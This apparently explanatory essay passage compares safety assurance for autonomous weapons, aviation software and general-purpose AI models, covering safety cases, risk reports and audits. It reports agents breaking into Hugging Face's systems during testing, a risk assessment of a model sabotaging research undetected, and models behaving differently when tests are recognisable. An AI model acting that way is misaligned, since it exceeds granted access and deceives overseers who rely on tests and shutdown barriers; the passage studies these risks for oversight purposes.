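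Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the person who activates one does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning those that target people and limiting the targets, duration and area of use of all others. A weapon that responds identically to identical images could still fall under the first ban if nobody can predict the limits of its effects.

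The opposing view is that rigorous testing and limits on use are enough. The US Department of Defense takes this approach in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. Developers have to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapons have to complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they have to stop or ask for further instructions. Supporters add that existing law prohibits any weapon that soldiers cannot direct at a military target, and that accurate machines might harm fewer civilians than frightened soldiers.

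The two sides agree more about limits than about testing. Suppose a missile can attack only ships that emit a particular radar signal, inside a square 10 km wide, for 20 minutes. Reviewers can check those limits much as engineers check the drone's altitude limit, and the missile has few chances to encounter something unforeseen. Testing provides weaker assurance for a weapon that identifies targets by appearance, because an enemy will try to create conditions that differ from those in the tests.

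### Safety cases for general-purpose models

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to make a safety case before training continues. A check before release comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI was still testing its agents in July when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A safety case at that point would be harder to write than one for a finished product, because it has to make claims about a model that does not exist yet. Engineers could test the latest checkpoint, but a new ability can appear before the next one. The stronger part of the case would probably concern the barriers around the model, such as which computers it can reach and how quickly staff can shut it down. As with the drone's monitor, engineers can specify and check these barriers more easily than the model's behaviour. The barriers still have to withstand a system that may be good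 at finding security flaws.

Anthropic published a risk judgement of this kind in a 2025 pilot report, which assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging research. The company judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. It based this judgement on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall level of risk but disputed some of the reasoning.

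Publishing the argument, rather than just stating that the model was safe, let outsiders find its weak points. But "very low" has no agreed numerical meaning. An aviation engineer would want to know whether it means one chance in 1,000 or one in a billion, and over how many hours or tasks. Some of the evidence also came from tests of the model's behaviour, and models can behave differently when a task looks like a test.

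The cruise-level adviser had a narrow job, and a slower algorithm could check its answers. Its output reached the aircraft only through a pilot, and a regulator agreed in advance what evidence would be sufficient. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of permitted uses, nobody can compute the right answer to most of its prompts, and as an agent it may act before anyone reads its output. Aviation regulators currently accept learned models only where the worst failure is moderate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models discuss catastrophic harm, which aviation would place at level A or beyond, but support their claims with evidence that would not satisfy a reviewer at level C.

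Outside audits can make that evidence more trustworthy. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for AI developers. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, kept the access controls it promised and told the public what it knew. It is harder to judge whether those tests and controls were enough, because the auditor has no equivalent of DO-178C's 71 objectives to check them against.
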